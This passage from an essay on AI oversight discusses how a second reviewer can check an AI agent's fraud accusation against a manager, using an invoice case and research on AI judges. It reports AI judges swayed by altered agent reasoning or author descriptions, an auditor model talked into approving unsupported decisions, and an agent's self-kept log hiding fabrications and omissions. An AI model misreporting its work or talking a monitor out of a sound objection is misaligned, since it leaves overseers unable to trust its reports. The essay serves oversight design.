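The experiment also didn't test the most important step for a second opinion, which is recording an overall assessment before seeing the irrelevant information. Its result resembles that of the Milan mammography experiment, in which delaying the AI's advice hardly changed the final answers but preserved a first reading made without it. A company that initially withholds the first verdict from a reviewer should therefore treat only the reviewer's first answer as free of that verdict's influence.

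### The source record and a neutral question

The next remedy is to give the reviewer the ledger, the mailbox and the contract folder instead of the agent's summary, and to ask a question such as "What could explain these nine payments?" instead of "Is this fraud?" These changes remove most of the framing. The reviewer can see the sixty other suppliers without contracts and read the manager's actual words.

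The closest experimental test for AI reviewers is Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), which used a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi copied runs in which an agent had done everything correctly and inserted one fault into each copy. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It could not tell them from the matching clean runs, which it flagged just as often, because it saw exactly the same text in both. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean runs.

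The two conditions differed in the instruction as well as in what the judge saw. The test was also easier than the invoice case, because each fault was in the record. But the first result doesn't depend on the model or the task. If the agent writes the same summary for a guilty manager and an innocent one, no reviewer can tell from the summary which manager is guilty.

Other experiments suggest that an agent's account can mislead a reviewer even when the reviewer also has the record. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that AI judges changed their verdicts when researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its recorded actions. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), AI reviewers missed flaws in a code change because of its author's description, then found all of them once the description was removed. Giving a reviewer the record instead of the agent's summary may therefore be safer than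 giving them both. None of these experiments involved an accusation against a person.

The evidence for simply starting a new session is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them under four conditions. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall with both missed errors and false alarms.

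| What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 28.6 |
| The whole conversation that produced the work | 27.1 |
| The finished work and the original request, in a new session | 23.8 |
| The whole conversation and its own earlier review | 21.7 |

Only the gap between the first and last rows was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper also reported clear advantages over the other two conditions, but those advantages disappeared when Song averaged all the runs except one with unreliable records. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that the first two rows differ in the reviewer's access to both the conversation and the request.

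Source records are long and often private. Giving a reviewer the finance department's whole mailbox exposes the messages of many people who have nothing to do with the case, and a model may overlook a crucial message among thousands. A company could reduce both problems by choosing a rule for what to extract before anyone looks at the results. The rule might select every supplier without a contract in the folder and every message that names the supplier under review. A program would then apply the rule and return every match, just as version-control software lists every changed line.

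The reviewer would still depend on the same evidence as the agent. The full mailbox contains the forged message, and the finance folder still won't contain the contract if the legal department keeps it.

### Letting the reviewer choose what to retrieve

Even a complete copy of the ledger and mailbox covers only the systems somebody thought to include. A reviewer with its own access can open the maintenance log and find the flood, which the agent never knew about. Giving the reviewer this access reduces framing further and, unlike the previous two remedies, can also provide new evidence.

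*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps AI judges to gather their own evidence. The judges decided whether other agents had succeeded at 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office documents. Some judges had only the agent's answer or the log of its actions. Others could also search the web or inspect the files and applications as the agent had left them.

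| Judge | F1 without access | F1 with access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

With access, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than all 13 models that Shi and colleagues tested without it, including the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1. The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest for databases, at 2 and 6. DeepSeek also did better when it could take more steps to investigate. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini improved from the low reasoning setting to the medium one but got worse at the highest, and DeepSeek's score hardly changed.

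Models that score in the seventies still make many mistakes, although newer models would probably do better. Access to tools doesn't prevent anchoring, since Brown and colleagues' judges had tools and still abandoned correct verdicts. The reviewer should therefore retrieve its evidence before it sees the agent's verdict.

Questioning the consulting agent is a poor substitute for examining the evidence directly. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), reviewers could question a work's author and then review the work again. They found somewhat more of the planted errors but raised 62% more false alarms. Song attributes the extra false alarms partly to reviewers inventing problems after running out of real ones, and partly to their criticising the conversation instead of the work. One factual question, such as which folders the agent searched, probably carries less risk than several rounds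 of debate.

Broader access also creates risks. Every additional reviewer who can read the company's mail is another possible source of leaks, and a manager who can see who has opened a file may realise that an investigation is under way. The reviewer may also repeat the agent's searches and end up at the same email. It could guard against this by listing the records it would expect to find if the payments were legitimate, and opening those first.

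### Looking for an innocent explanation

The reviewer can also look for the best case against the accusation. In Brenner and colleagues' study, readers who had each seen only one side came closer to agreeing when they thought about the side they hadn't seen. But an imagined explanation adds no facts, so it is more useful if the reviewer asks what evidence would exist if it were true. If the supplier did emergency repairs, there should be a maintenance entry, an invoice for the work and someone at the warehouse who remembers the pumps.

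The manager may be able to give an explanation that nobody wrote down. This can add evidence, but it also exposes the reviewer to a persuasive account from the person with the most to lose.

Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment on that risk. One AI model made 150 decisions about matters such as purchases and access to systems, and a second model audited them. Each decision had some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the relevant policy. In most versions, the first model could reply after the auditor's initial verdict. In about 12% of cases, the auditor then changed an unfavourable verdict to "compliant", sometimes with caveats, although the reply contained no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence cut this to 4%. When the first model couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases, but with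 so few cases the true rate could be above 10%.

Every decision in that experiment lacked adequate support, so a reply could only do harm. In a real inquiry, the manager might point to the flood and resolve the matter quickly. The essay's proposed safeguard suits both situations. An auditor who objects that a fact is unsupported should withdraw the objection only if the other party supplies evidence for that fact or the auditor explains why the fact is no longer necessary. The author concedes that this rule is very strict, because a good argument about facts already known can also justify changing one's mind.

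Sometimes asking is unsafe or impossible. The manager might delete the remaining records, the agent might not have permission to contact staff, or the person who knew the supplier might have left the company. If the only danger is that someone will destroy evidence, the company can copy the records before asking. It can also ask someone else a routine question without mentioning any suspicion, such as asking the warehouse what work the supplier did. If none of this is possible, the reviewer should write the strongest innocent explanation it can and state that the manager has not had a chance to answer.

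### Checking through a separate channel

The remaining remedy is to check for false evidence directly, either by verifying where a document came from or by establishing the same fact again in a way that the original error or forgery couldn't have affected.

The first step is to find out who writes each record. Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describe a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway each keep a separate log. In one scenario, the agent's log has a valid digital signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the same account. The signature shows where the listed entries came from, but not whether the agent left any out.

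Yue Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A cryptographic check of that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

In the invoice case, the company can check the payments against the bank statement, the missing contract against the legal department's files, and the message against the door records. None of these sources is infallible (for example, a colleague could have borrowed the manager's door card), but forging the message would not have changed them.

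### Why two documents from one ledger are one source

A case file with many documents can look better supported than it is. Suppose the agent attaches a payments report and a spending summary, both showing nine payments without a contract number. The accounting software produced both from the same ledger, so if the contract numbers were lost when the company changed systems, both documents will contain the same error.

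In the invoice case, even a reviewer who never misreads anything learns more from a separate source than from a second report on the same ledger. Damning evidence appears in 90% of guilty cases and 10% of innocent ones, so finding it multiplies the odds of fraud by nine. Since 10% of such cases are fraud, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second damning document from a separate source multiplies them by nine again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. A second report from the same ledger will match the first whether the manager is guilty or innocent, so it leaves the probability at 50%.

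A reviewer can test whether two documents are independent by asking whether one mistake or one person could have changed both. The answer also depends on the fact in dispute. Copies of an email in both the sender's and recipient's mailboxes are good evidence that it was sent, but they don't help establish who typed it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field evidence for measuring again comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. The factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

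Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
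- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings during unannounced visits, called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

The back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Towards the end of the experiment, they also visited plants still under the old system, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant met the legal limit. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checkers found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

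Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues still found an improvement when they compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems. The change therefore didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

Because all these plants got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much the back-checks achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Back-checks might do little, for example, if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. The researchers found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but that evidence came from outside the randomised comparison.

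The experiment also dealt with auditors who had a financial reason to please the plants. A consulting agent may instead be honestly mistaken, and paying it for accuracy would make no sense. But a new measurement can expose an error whatever its cause. The back-checkers took new readings at the chimney and the waste pipe. A second auditor who only read the first one's report would have seen a plausible number just under the limit.

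A company could copy two parts of this system. Someone other than the consulting agent could choose the reviewer, so the agent can't keep returning to one that tends to agree. The company could also check a random fifth of the agent's fraud reports against sources the agent didn't use. In the invoice case, about 17 of 50 checked reports should turn out to be right. The company would then have a measured error rate in place of the invented figures used here.

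Such checks are slow and often need a person, so a company can't run them on every suspicion. They are most worthwhile before an action that is hard to undo, such as dismissing the manager or calling the police. Separate evidence also improves the second opinion more than anything else on this list. When both reviewers find fraud, it raises the probability that they are right from 47% to 70%.

### When the reviewer cannot get new evidence

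Often the reviewer has only the case file. It can still judge whether the agent's conclusion follows from the documents, but it can't vouch for the documents. A report that says "I agree, this is fraud" hides the difference. A more accurate report on the invoice file might read:

> If the nine ledger lines and the message are genuine and complete, they are consistent with either fraud or an undocumented emergency purchase. This opinion uses the same documents as the agent's and does not confirm them. Nobody has established who sent the message or whether the legal department holds a contract. The contract register and the door records would help most.

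The opening condition separates the reasoning from the facts. The next sentence is a warning to the recipient not to count the two opinions as two pieces of evidence, and the rest states the remaining doubt as something a person can look up.

Yue Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar practice for auditors. If the record that would settle a claim is missing, the auditor should report that the claim is "undecidable" and name the missing record. In one scenario, no surviving log shows an approval, but the server lost its log for the hour in question. The approval may have existed, so the auditor should not report a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate problem.

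The reviewer should also put the limitation in the verdict itself. "Fraud confirmed, subject to verification" and "fraud not established" could describe the same file, but a busy reader will remember the first as a confirmation. Strange Loop Canon calls a related failure "caveat laundering", in which an auditor turns a missing fact into a careful-sounding caveat and approves the decision anyway. If the consulting agent passes the opinion on to a person, it should forward the original wording, because a summary could easily drop the condition.

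A reviewer can sometimes be more definite. If the only evidence in the file were that the contract is missing, the reviewer could say that this doesn't show fraud, even if every document is genuine. That conclusion concerns the agent's reasoning, which the reviewer can check in full.

### The remedies in the invoice case

The table is based on the assumptions that the flood was real, the legal department has the contract, and a colleague forged the message about deleting records.

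| Remedy | What happens | What it could correct | What could still mislead the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the first verdict | The reviewer records a view of the file before learning that the agent suspects fraud | Agreement out of deference | The omission of the sixty other suppliers |
| Provide the source record and a neutral question | The reviewer reads the ledger, mailbox and contract folder, and lists possible explanations | The omission of the sixty suppliers and the loaded wording | The flood, recorded only in the maintenance log |
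| Let the reviewer retrieve evidence | The reviewer opens the maintenance log | The missing explanation for the payments | The contract, in a system it cannot open |
| Hear the other side | The manager explains the repairs and denies writing the message | The assumption that the manager has no answer | Uncertainty about whether the denial is true |
| Check through a separate channel | The legal department finds the contract, and the door records show that the manager had left | The missing contract and the forged message | An error in the door records |
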